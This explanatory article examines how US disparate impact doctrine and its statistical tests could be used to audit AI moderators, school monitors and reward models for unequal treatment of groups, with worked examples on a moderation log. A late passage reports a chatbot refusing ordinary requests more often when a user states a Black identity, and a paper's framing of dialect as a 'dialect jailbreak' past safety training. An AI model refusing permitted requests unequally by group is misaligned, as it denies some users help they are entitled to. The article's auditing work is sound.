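# Auditing AI moderators, monitors and reward models for disparate impact

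## Disparate impact law and the AI systems that oversee people

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States anti-discrimination law. It applies to neutrally worded rules that exclude a much larger share of one protected group than of another. The law defines these groups by race, sex, religion and similar traits. An employer who uses such a rule breaks the law unless the rule serves a real business need, and nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

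Lawyers developed disparate impact doctrine in cases about diploma requirements and aptitude tests. Some now want to apply it to software, and AI overseers are a hard case. An AI overseer is an AI system that judges what people or other AI systems do and acts on that judgement, for example by taking down a post, alerting a school to a pupil's message, or scoring the answers from which a chatbot learns. Companies and schools install these systems to protect people. It is an open question whether a legal test built for hiring can show when the systems protect some groups less well than others, and the answer depends on what the test requires.

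### Griggs v. Duke Power

Disparate impact doctrine starts with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. The company let Black employees work only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four all-white departments. It dropped that policy in 1965, the year Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect.

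In place of that policy, the company required workers to have a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor, as it had required of new hires in the other departments since 1955. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees who wanted any job outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it allowed existing employees without a diploma to transfer if they passed the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. Neither test measured the ability to learn a particular job. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

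In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included these two.

The lower courts found no intention to discriminate behind the requirements, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand. It also noted, as a sign of goodwill, that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. Duke Power still lost, because Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as at motives, and because the company had no evidence that its requirements picked better workers. It had adopted them without any real study. A vice president testified that the company thought they would raise the general quality of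 the workforce. But white employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule kept doing the work well and were promoted at about the same rate as everyone else.

A test with the same gap in pass rates could have been lawful if Duke Power had shown that it predicted job performance. The Court said that Congress had not told employers to prefer the less qualified. The opinion concluded that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

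### Who has to prove what

*Griggs* put the burden of justification on the employer. In 1989 the Court moved part of it back, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery whose cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and whose other workers were mostly white. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine as the EEOC has applied it, recounts what followed. The Court held that raw figures for the whole workforce were not enough, and that the workers had to name the specific practice that caused the imbalance. It also held that the employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason, while the workers carried the burden of persuading the court. Congress overrode that second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and left the first in place. A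 case that gets past the early motions now runs as follows:

1. The plaintiff proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer who fails here loses.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

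Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* gives the example of a warehouse that turns away anyone who cannot lift 50 pounds, a rule that excludes far more women than men. The employer answers that its staff move heavy boxes all day. If a rejected applicant then shows that most boxes weigh under 25 pounds, or that machines could lift them, the rule fails under disparate impact law.

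The statute does not define business necessity, and it is not settled how good the alternative in step three has to be. The Office of Legal Counsel adds the words "equally effective" in brackets when it quotes the provision, but they are not in the text that Congress passed. This uncertainty about the alternative may hardly matter for a lifting rule, but it matters a good deal for an AI system, where a change that narrows a gap between groups may also make the system slightly less accurate.

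Disparate treatment, the other main form of unlawful discrimination, means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, openly or covertly. A landlord does this openly by advertising that families with children need not apply, and an employer does it covertly by accepting everyone's application but hiring only white people. The plaintiff has to show that the trait drove the decision. With software, the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact is less clear. Amazon once built a program to screen résumés, trained it on ten years of past applications, and found that it marked down graduates of women's colleges. Although nobody at Amazon had planned this, Brookings classes it as disparate treatment because the program sorted people by signs of their sex. A court might disagree. A women's college is a proxy, a visible sign of a group membership that nobody recorded.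 AI overseers constantly encounter proxies, including dialects, names and turns of phrase.

In practice, employers have relied on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The law firm Seyfarth describes them as the EEOC's framework for assessing adverse impact (the Guidelines' term for a disparity) and for validating selection methods. Validating a test means showing with evidence that it measures what the job needs. Under the Guidelines, a hiring procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it. A rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule helps to decide when a gap is large enough to count as adverse impact.

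The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would leave *Griggs* and the 1991 Act in force. It would also make little difference to someone who uses the Guidelines' arithmetic to audit a moderation system, since the method doesn't depend on an agency's endorsement.

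### Moderators, monitors and reward models

An AI moderator decides whether to allow a post, a prompt or an answer. It scores each item, such as a comment or a video, for each kind of content that the rules forbid. If a score passes a threshold the company has set, the system removes the item, hides it from some viewers, cuts off its advertising income or sends it to a human reviewer. *Newman v. Google LLC* (N.D. Cal. 2023) describes how YouTube's algorithm tags certain videos as unsuitable for some audiences, which hides them from pupils at schools that have switched on the site's Restricted Mode. Many chatbot moderators are guard models, which are language models trained to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. When a guard model labels a question unsafe, the user typically gets a refusal.

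A monitor follows people over time. It processes their searches, messages, documents or habits of use and produces an alert, or an estimate such as "this user is probably under 18", which a person or another program then acts on. For example, if a pupil types into a school document late at night that nobody would miss her, the software flags the sentence and notifies a counsellor, who rings her parents the next morning. It might do the same for a pupil who is copying out song lyrics.

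A reward model works further from view. Developers show people pairs of chatbot answers and ask which is better, then train a model to give each answer a numerical score that fits those choices. In the usual method, the score *r* has a definite meaning: the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a landlord to repair the heating. The reward model scores a polite, specific draft 2.0 and a vague one 0.8. The difference of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% chance that a person would choose the polite draft. During training, the developers' software makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. The reward model never blocks or reports anyone, but it later affects people through the behaviour of a chatbot that millions may use.

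An AI overseer makes a false flag when it treats a harmless case as harmful, and a miss when it lets a harmful case through. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it doesn't. Suppose a moderator reviews 10,000 harmless posts and 500 harmful ones in a day, and flags 300 of the harmless posts and 400 of the harmful ones. Its false-flag rate is 3% and its miss rate is 20%, yet more than four in ten of its 700 flags are on harmless posts. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more harmful posts but also flag more harmless ones.

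| Overseer | False flag | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | A joke between friends disappears as hate speech | A threat stays up |
| Monitor | A counsellor questions a pupil about a poem | Nobody notices a pupil in danger |
| Reward model (nearest equivalent) | A sound answer gets a low score | A harmful answer gets a high score |

Errors by AI moderators and monitors distribute harm in a way that has no good parallel in hiring. An aptitude test that wrongly rejects an applicant harms the applicant, while one that wrongly passes an applicant mostly harms the employer. A moderator's misses usually hurt the target of the abuse, who may well belong to the same group as the people it flags by mistake. The same system can remove a Black user's harmless post and leave up a slur that the user later sees. A monitor that under-reacts to one group of pupils harms them because they go without help.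 An auditor who counts only removals or alerts will therefore miss the harm done when the system fails to act.

### Why the doctrine seldom applies as law

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. A company that scanned its own staff's messages and disciplined people based on the alerts would have to comply with it. But taking down a stranger's video or scoring a chatbot's answer is not an employment decision.

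Other federal statutes apply versions of the doctrine to housing, lending and voting, but no freestanding federal rule against disparate impact covers education, public accommodations or the sale of goods and services, as Brookings points out. School monitoring comes closest to an exception. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money, including most school districts, and regulations under it extended the ban to disparate impact. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, only the government has been able to bring disparate impact cases under Title VI, and the Justice Department has now repealed its own disparate impact regulations, according to Chiraag Bains's *When Machines Discriminate*. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact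 For Discrimination Cases*.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms, by forbidding courts to treat a website as the publisher of what other people post on it. Courts in California read this broadly and count a decision to take material down as a publisher's decision. A group of LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube for removing, restricting and demonetising their videos. In September 2022 the court called their evidence of intentional discrimination "very thin" but sufficient to state a claim under California's civil rights law, partly because YouTube had restricted innocuous videos, such as ones about drinking tea. It still dismissed the claim under Section 230. The video makers then cited an appeals court in another part of the country that had read the statute more narrowly. In *Divino Group LLC et al v. Google LLC et al* (2023), the Northern District of California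 rejected this argument because the other case concerned quite different conduct and did not bind a court in California.

Section 230 also protects platforms that fail to remove harmful posts. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two plaintiffs argued that anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook had incited violence against them and their villages in Myanmar. The court held that Section 230 barred the suit because third parties had written the posts, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026) reported. Federal law on public accommodations does not help plaintiffs get around Section 230 either, because the Ninth Circuit has ruled that YouTube is not a "place of public accommodation", according to MediaPost's *Court Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Battle With 'Misandry Today'*.

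Disparate impact claims about reward models face a different obstacle, which is that no disparate impact statute plainly regulates a chatbot giving some people worse answers. Section 230 may not protect the company from such claims, because it covers liability for other people's words and a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own.

In *Newman*, Black and Hispanic creators brought a federal race discrimination claim against YouTube, which failed in 2021 because the statute requires intent and they had not alleged any. They then turned to contract law, since YouTube's guidelines promised to apply the rules "to everyone equally". The Northern District of California accepted in 2023 that this was a binding promise and that an algorithm could plausibly break it, but the claim failed because the evidence was too weak. The creators offered a chart comparing 32 of their restricted videos with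 58 unrestricted ones by white users, 26 of which came from large corporations that the complaint counted as white. Some of the pairs made no sense. A few did suggest unequal treatment, including two sets of similar boxing videos and some equally gory Halloween make-up tutorials, but the judge could not tell from these how the algorithm had treated the rest of either group's videos, and it may just have been erratic.

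The law professor Eric Goldman made a similar complaint about the LGBTQ creators' suit in his blog post *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation* (2022), arguing that anyone can find inconsistencies on a site that size. Hand-picked pairs cannot show whether a moderator is biased or merely unreliable. To tell the difference, an auditor needs the whole log of decisions, including those on harmless posts, and some way of telling which group each author belongs to.

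## The statistical tests, worked through on a moderation log

Suppose an auditor has a log of every decision a moderator made in a month, with a column giving each author's group. In this fictional log, authors in group A wrote 10,000 posts, and the moderator removed 300 of them. Authors in group B wrote 1,000 posts, and the moderator removed 60.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
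| Posts written | 10,000 | 1,000 | |
| Posts removed | 300 (3%) | 60 (6%) | 2.00 |
| Posts kept | 9,700 (97%) | 940 (94%) | 0.97 |

Nobody has checked which of the 360 removals were mistakes, so the auditor can compare the groups' overall removal rates but not their rates of mistaken removal.

### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC (2024) sets out the four-fifths rule in section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines. Federal enforcement agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally won't if it is above four-fifths. "Selection" here means getting the job or passing the test, so the natural equivalent in moderation is a post that stays up. The two groups' posts stay up at rates of 94% and 97%, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.97, so the moderator passes easily.

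Counting removals in the same log gives the opposite result. The moderator removes 3% of group A's posts and 6% of group B's. Because removal is the bad outcome, the auditor divides group A's rate by group B's. The ratio is 0.5, so the moderator falls well below the 0.8 threshold and fails.

This happens because removals are rare. Write *a* and *b* for the removal rates of the two groups. If the auditor counts posts kept, the moderator fails when 1 − *b* is less than 0.8 × (1 − *a*), which rearranges to

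*b* > 0.2 + 0.8*a*

With *a* at 3%, the moderator would fail only if it removed more than 22.4% of B's posts, over seven times A's rate. If it removed none of A's posts, it could remove 20% of B's and still pass. A moderator that removes less than 20% of every group's posts therefore cannot fail the rule in this form, however much its removal rates differ between groups.

If the auditor counts removals, the moderator fails when *b* is more than 1.25 times *a*, which here means above 3.75%. That threshold seems reasonable at these rates, but when the outcome is very rare, a few posts can change the result. For example, a moderator that removes 8 posts in 10,000 from one group and 11 in 10,000 from another would fail.

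This problem often doesn't arise with hiring tests, because many people pass and many fail. The *Griggs* pass rates of 58% and 6% have a ratio of 0.10, and the corresponding failure rates of 42% and 94% have a ratio of 0.45, so the tests fail the four-fifths rule by either measure. Layoffs are more like moderation. If a firm dismisses 3% of one group and 6% of another, the dismissal rates have a ratio of 0.50, which fails the rule, but the retention rates of 97% and 94% have a ratio of 0.97, which passes.

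Some measures give the same answer whichever outcome the auditor counts. The difference between the rates is 3 percentage points either way. B's odds of removal are 60 to 940 and A's are 300 to 9,700, so the odds ratio is 2.06, and counting the other outcome only inverts it. Neither measure has an official threshold like 0.8, so the auditor has to justify one.

Counting removals makes more sense for a moderator, since authors would complain about removals. A company that is free to count posts left up instead can pass the four-fifths test on almost any log.

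### Could chance explain the gap?

The four-fifths rule doesn't account for sample size. If A had 100 posts with 3 removals and B had 50 posts with 3 removals, the rates would still be 3% and 6%, but reversing a single decision would move B's rate by two points. A significance test accounts for sample size by estimating how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the moderator were equally likely to remove a post from either group.

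The usual test for two rates divides the gap by the amount that luck would typically contribute:

*z* = (*p*_B − *p*_A) / √( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B) )

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the two removal rates, *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of posts, and *p* is the removal rate for both groups together. In the log, *p* is 360 out of 11,000, or 3.27%. The denominator, called the standard error, is 0.59 percentage points. The gap is 3 points, so *z* is about 5.1, which means the gap is about five times as large as a typical chance gap. A gap this large, in either direction, would occur by chance in fewer than one log in a million.

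Courts express the same idea in standard deviations. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), Mexican Americans made up 79% of a Texas county's population but only 39% of the people summoned for grand jury duty over eleven years. The Supreme Court calculated that the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations, and observed that a social scientist would doubt that selection was random once a difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations". The difference in the moderation log exceeds both thresholds, which correspond to roughly a 5% and about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm.

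The U.S. Supreme Court applied the yardstick to employment a few months later in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), where the result depended on which labour market was used for comparison. A suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The government compared this with the whole area, where 15.4% of teachers were Black. At that rate, the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city of St. Louis, which was trying to keep its own teaching staff 50% Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%, the expected number of Black hires was about 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which labour market was the right one.

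A moderation log avoids part of this dispute because it contains every case the moderator decided. In *Hazelwood*, the parties could not agree on how many applicants had been Black, though the U.S. Supreme Court said that such figures would be "very relevant". But an auditor still has to choose a comparison. Suppose group B's authors mostly post in political forums, where the moderator removes 6% of each group's posts. Comparing authors within each forum would make the gap disappear. Whether that clears the moderator depends on why it is stricter in those forums, because that strictness may be the practice that harms group B.

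### Small logs, large logs and gaps that matter

Suppose the auditor has only a tenth of the data: 1,000 posts from A with 30 removals, and 100 posts from B with 6. Every rate and ratio is the same as before, but the standard error rises to 1.87 points and *z* drops to about 1.6. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine, and a court looking for two or three standard deviations would not find them. With only six removals from B, the auditor can't rule out chance, even though the moderator is no fairer than before.

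The EEOC anticipated this in the Guidelines. A gap that breaks the four-fifths rule may not count as adverse impact if the differences are "based on small numbers and are not statistically significant". If the figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. The second option suits software particularly well because a company may run the same model on several sites.

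The Guidelines also allow a gap that passes the four-fifths rule to count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The full log may qualify when measured by posts kept, because its impact ratio is 0.97 but its *z* is 5.1.

The word "practical" matters because, for a given gap in removal rates, *z* grows with the square root of the sample size. Suppose a platform removes 3.00% of 10 million posts from A and 3.06% of 1 million posts from B. Then *z* is about 3.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gap is only 600 extra removals among B's million posts, or one for every 1,667 posts. On a large platform almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the auditor can't use the test to judge whether the difference is worth fixing.

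A confidence interval shows the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it in terms that a reader can judge without knowing what a standard deviation is. For the full log, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points, or 15 to 45 extra removals per thousand posts by group B. Even the low end is half of group A's removal rate.

Posts by the same author are not independent, but all of these figures treat them as if they were, which makes the result look far more certain than the log supports. One prolific author with an unusual turn of phrase might account for a dozen of the removals. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of posts per author and *r* is how strongly the moderator's decisions about one author's posts are correlated, from 0 to 1. With ten posts per author and *r* at 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large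 and *z* falls from 5.1 to 2.6, which still passes the threshold of two standard deviations but not three.

### Many groups and many rules

A single total can also hide where a gap comes from. Suppose the 360 removals fall under two rules:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed as hate speech | 100 (1%) | 40 (4%) |
| Removed as spam | 200 (2%) | 20 (2%) |

The moderator acts against group B's posts under the hate speech rule at four times the rate for group A's, and under the spam rule at the same rate for both groups. The overall ratio of 2 averages these two ratios. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies would usually examine the individual steps of a selection process only if the total showed an adverse impact. This policy works poorly for moderation, because a gap in a group's favour on one rule can cancel out a gap against it on another. Even in employment,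 the Supreme Court limited the policy in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), holding that an employer could not defend a test with a disparate impact by pointing to a balanced final list of promotions.

But splitting the log means running more tests. An auditor who compares ten groups with everyone else under five rules runs 50 tests. If the auditor flags every gap larger than two standard deviations, they should expect two or three false alarms even if the moderator treats every group the same. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a gap then has to exceed about 3.3 standard deviations to be flagged.

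As a shortcut, auditors often report the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated this gap for a moderator with a true error rate of 10% in every language or dialect. With ten groups and 100 randomly drawn test results for each, the average gap was 9.2 percentage points. An auditor unaware that chance alone can produce such a gap would report that the moderator made several times as many errors in one language as in another.

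| Groups compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The table gives the expected gaps from the simulation in percentage points, all due to chance alone. The 9.2 is for ten groups with 100 cases each and a true rate of 10%. Each group's measured rate then has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest of ten random draws is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above the lowest, which makes a gap of a little over 9 points. Adding groups widens the gap, and quadrupling the cases in each group only halves it. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems of this kind, but anyone can repeat the simulation in a few lines of code.

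The choice of baseline can lead to the same mistake. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models hiring, lending and medical triage decisions in which only the person's name changed. In an earlier draft, they divided the spread of scores across six groups by the difference between two runs of the same case, and read the result, about 2.4, as a substantial disparity. They then proved that the ratio would average about 2.25 with no disparity at all, because the range of six draws is on average wider than the difference between two, so almost all of their finding was an artefact.

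In four of the hiring comparisons in their corrected results, a randomisation test found a consistent difference between groups even though the gap between the best- and worst-scoring groups was no wider than noise would produce. Names that signalled a white man got the lowest scores, by a small margin. The best-to-worst gap can miss a small, consistent difference like this because it uses only the two extremes and ignores whether the same groups keep scoring highest.

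The bootstrap, the usual way to put error bars on an awkward statistic, also fails here. The analyst draws new samples at random from the observed data, with repeats allowed, recalculates the gap each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The best rate minus the worst can never be negative, so the resampled gaps sit above zero even when the true gap is zero. Noise has already inflated the observed gap, and resampling adds more noise. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations with ten groups, the interval never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the 95% interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

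They recommend a permutation test instead. The auditor shuffles the outcomes among the groups, keeping each group the same size, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of shuffles, the average gap is the one to expect under equal treatment, and the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value. If the posts are clustered by author, the auditor keeps each author's posts together when shuffling. The report should give the observed gap, the expected gap and the difference between them, along with each group's rate and interval.

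With only two groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about half a point on the full log, compared with the 3 points observed. On a log one-tenth the size, it would produce about 1.5 points, half of the observed gap. This comparison shows the weakness of the smaller log's evidence much more clearly than its *z* of 1.6 does.

Sample size also limits what an auditor can detect. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, when the error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group that the system serves 10 points worse than the rest. A 5-point shortfall needs about 800. These numbers hardly change between 5, 10 and 20 groups, but they apply to every cell the auditor wants to compare. Ten languages, two kinds of error and five kinds of content make 100 cells, or 80,000 cases at the stricter standard. (The paper's own trial of five moderation systems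 in eleven languages used fewer than 150 cases per language for one of its two error rates.)

When removal rates are as low as 3%, an auditor needs more posts to detect a given ratio between two groups' rates than if removals were common. By the standard formula for two groups, an auditor needs about 750 posts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 6%. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 3.75%, the threshold for breaking the four-fifths rule on removals, the auditor needs about 9,100 posts from each.

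Searching for gaps until one turns up makes false alarms more likely. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views, 20 per group, and choose between two everyday actions. With six racial groups and a choice that splits evenly, chance alone produces an average gap of about 28 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. They correctly tested each gap against simulations in which every group shared one rate. But when a scenario showed no significant gap, they could write a new one up to three times, and they didn't adjust the p-values for the extra attempts. If no gaps were real, four attempts at a 5% risk would produce a false alarm in about 19% of their 804 combinations of activity and group type, or roughly 150. They kept 506 cases, far more than chance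 would produce, so most of the gaps are probably real. The p-values can't show which ones, and as they acknowledge, the collection can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are.

### The missing group column

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. This is reasonable in employment, because the Guidelines require employers to keep records of the effect of their tests by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer keeps no such records and has few workers from a group compared with the local labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. However, ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration wants to drop a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of private employers to send the EEOC a demographic report on their workforce each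 year.

Most platforms have never recorded their users' race, so an auditor of a moderator usually has to use a proxy, such as the author's name, dialect or neighbourhood. School districts do record pupils' race, so an auditor of a school monitor may not need one.

Proxies make mistakes, and the mistakes shrink the gap. Suppose the moderator really does remove 6% of posts by group B and 3% of posts by group A, and the auditor sorts posts by a proxy. Of the posts that get the label "B", 70% are truly B's. Of those that get the label "A", 5% are truly B's. The auditor will then see

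label B: 0.70 × 6% + 0.30 × 3% = 5.10%

label A: 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.15%

The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1.95, and the ratio from 2 to 1.62. In general, the visible gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two shares, here 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. If the labels again divide the log into 10,000 and 1,000 posts, *z* drops from 5.1 to 3.3. The auditor would need more than twice as much data to bring it back to 5.1.

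In a group of 10,000 posts, the 5% means that 500 of group B's posts have the wrong label, while 700 have the right one, so this proxy finds fewer than 60% of group B's posts. Proxies for small minorities tend to have this problem, because even a low error rate in a large majority adds up to a lot of people.

An auditor who knows the two shares can correct the figure by dividing 1.95 by 0.65. To estimate the shares, the auditor can ask a random sample of authors which group they belong to. Under the Guidelines, employers who test very large numbers of applicants may similarly keep group records for only a suitable sample. The corrected figure is subject to all the survey's uncertainty, though, and people who answer surveys may not be typical.

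The arithmetic also assumes that the moderator removes group B's posts at 6% whichever label the proxy gives their authors, and this assumption can easily fail. Suppose instead that the moderator reacts to a dialect, which appears in half of group B's posts and nobody else's. It removes 9% of posts in the dialect and 3% of all others. Group B's overall rate is still 6%, but an auditor who sorts posts by dialect will find 9% against 3%, a gap twice as large as the one between the groups. The proxy now exaggerates the racial gap because it selects the posts that cause that gap.

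A name that suggests someone is Black or white also suggests their social class. When Morla and colleagues checked how the names in their study were perceived, the intended race was almost perfectly clear, and perceived class closely tracked perceived race. A gap in results between Black and white names therefore reflects both race and class, and an audit that uses names alone can't separate the two.

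Two good indicators of the same group can still produce different results. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared dialect with stated identity by asking two chatbot models to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated an identity in standard English, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same with "White" or "Singaporean". In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

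Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, so all the refusal results come from the other model, Gemma-3-12B. Stating a Black identity raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one. The gap between African American English and standard English was only about 0.6 points. An auditor whose log recorded dialect but not stated identity would therefore have reported almost nothing and missed a serious problem.

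Haq and Saldías's counts suggest that the opening line about the user led to more refusals than dialect did, although the paper calls the result a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets past the model's safety training. Nearly all the refusals, 1,705 out of 1,743, were what the paper calls soft: the model asked for the full prompt, for example, or said it didn't understand. African American English drew 116 of these and plain standard English drew 95, so dialect made little difference. A stated Black identity drew 630, the most of any identity, and the stated white and Singaporean identities drew 848 between them. Some of these replies may show confusion about a sentence fragment and have little to do with caution.

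Haq and Saldías point out that real users rarely announce their race before asking a question, so the dialect comparison is closer to ordinary use. But each dialect prompt contained only one instruction in the dialect, which they drafted with the help of a language model and checked against linguistic guides. The sentence to be completed stayed in standard English. A gap of 0.6 points on prompts like these is weak evidence about how a model would treat someone who writes whole messages in the dialect.

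## The case for auditing overseers by disparate impact

A disparate impact case starts with measuring a gap between groups, then turns to justification and alternatives. The civil rights lawyers who want to apply the doctrine to AI care as much about these later steps as about the first. The fullest version of their argument is the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* (2026), written by Chiraag Bains, who worked in the Biden White House and had already made a shorter version of the argument for Brookings. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues along the same lines in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Bains thanks Burrows for comments on his report, so the two are better read as one school of thought than as independent sources. Both write mostly about hiring, housing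 and lending.

### The advocates' argument

They start from the premise that software has no intentions and its developers seldom want it to discriminate, so a law that requires a motive will miss most of the harm. In one of Bains's examples, people who labelled tweets to train hate speech detectors disproportionately marked posts in Black vernacular English as offensive or abusive, possibly without meaning any harm. Models trained on those labels then flagged such posts at disproportionately high rates.

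Courts have begun to see such cases. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination for lack of evidence of intent but let his disparate impact claims go ahead. The judge did not find that Workday's software discriminates.

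The advocates also argue that anyone with the records can count whom a large model rejects, even when its own developers can't fully explain why it rejected a particular person. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights overstates the problem when it says no one can detect whether an opaque model uses protected traits. Morla and colleagues changed only the name in otherwise identical cases, which can expose such use without access to the model's internals. But a test like that covers only the signals the tester thinks to vary, while comparing outcomes can reveal a gap between groups whatever its cause.

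The argument fits AI overseers best at the necessity step. Burrows reduces this step to one question about any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Bains's most instructive example is an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have made this mistake, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. The same objection applies to a moderator, because it learns from labels that are meant to indicate harm but may record only what annoyed the labellers.

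As Burrows stresses, the doctrine forbids only unjustified gaps and does not require equal outcomes. A tenant-screening case, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, shows the kind of alternative the advocates have in mind. SafeRent's scores did not properly account for housing vouchers, which pay about 73% of the rent on average. With such a voucher, the tenant of a $1,500 flat would owe $405, but software that ignores the voucher assesses her ability to pay the full $1,500. Black and Hispanic people are overrepresented among voucher holders, so the error mostly affected them. Counting the voucher would narrow the gap and give landlords a better estimate of who can pay. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million.

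Few alternatives are as obviously better as that one. Bains relies on a more general point, called model multiplicity. For most prediction tasks, developers can build many models of about the same accuracy, and some will have smaller gaps than others. Developers won't find those models unless they look, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to look. The evidence for that incentive is weaker than the argument for it. After the Massachusetts attorney general faulted the student lender Earnest for failing to test its models, the company paid $2.5 million and agreed to start testing. This shows that a company will test once a regulator has caught it, but not that others tested in advance to avoid being caught.

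Bains also predicts that companies using biased AI will lose out to competitors. If so, liability would be less necessary. This is more plausible for employers, who lose good workers when they wrongly reject them, than for platforms, which lose very little when they wrongly remove a small group's posts. An outside standard may therefore matter more for moderators than for the hiring tools the advocates write about.

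### The three steps applied to overseers

The doctrine's steps carry over to the three kinds of overseer roughly like this:

| Overseer | Practice challenged | Purpose that would justify it | Alternative to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | The score above which it removes a post as hate speech | Keeping attacks and threats away from the people they target | A different threshold, or human review of borderline posts |
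| Monitor | The labels that taught it which messages signal danger | Getting help to pupils in danger | Labels based on what counsellors found when they followed up |
| Reward model | The preference dataset that trained it | Predicting which answers the chatbot's users would find better | Choices from a wider range of people, or different weights on the existing ones |

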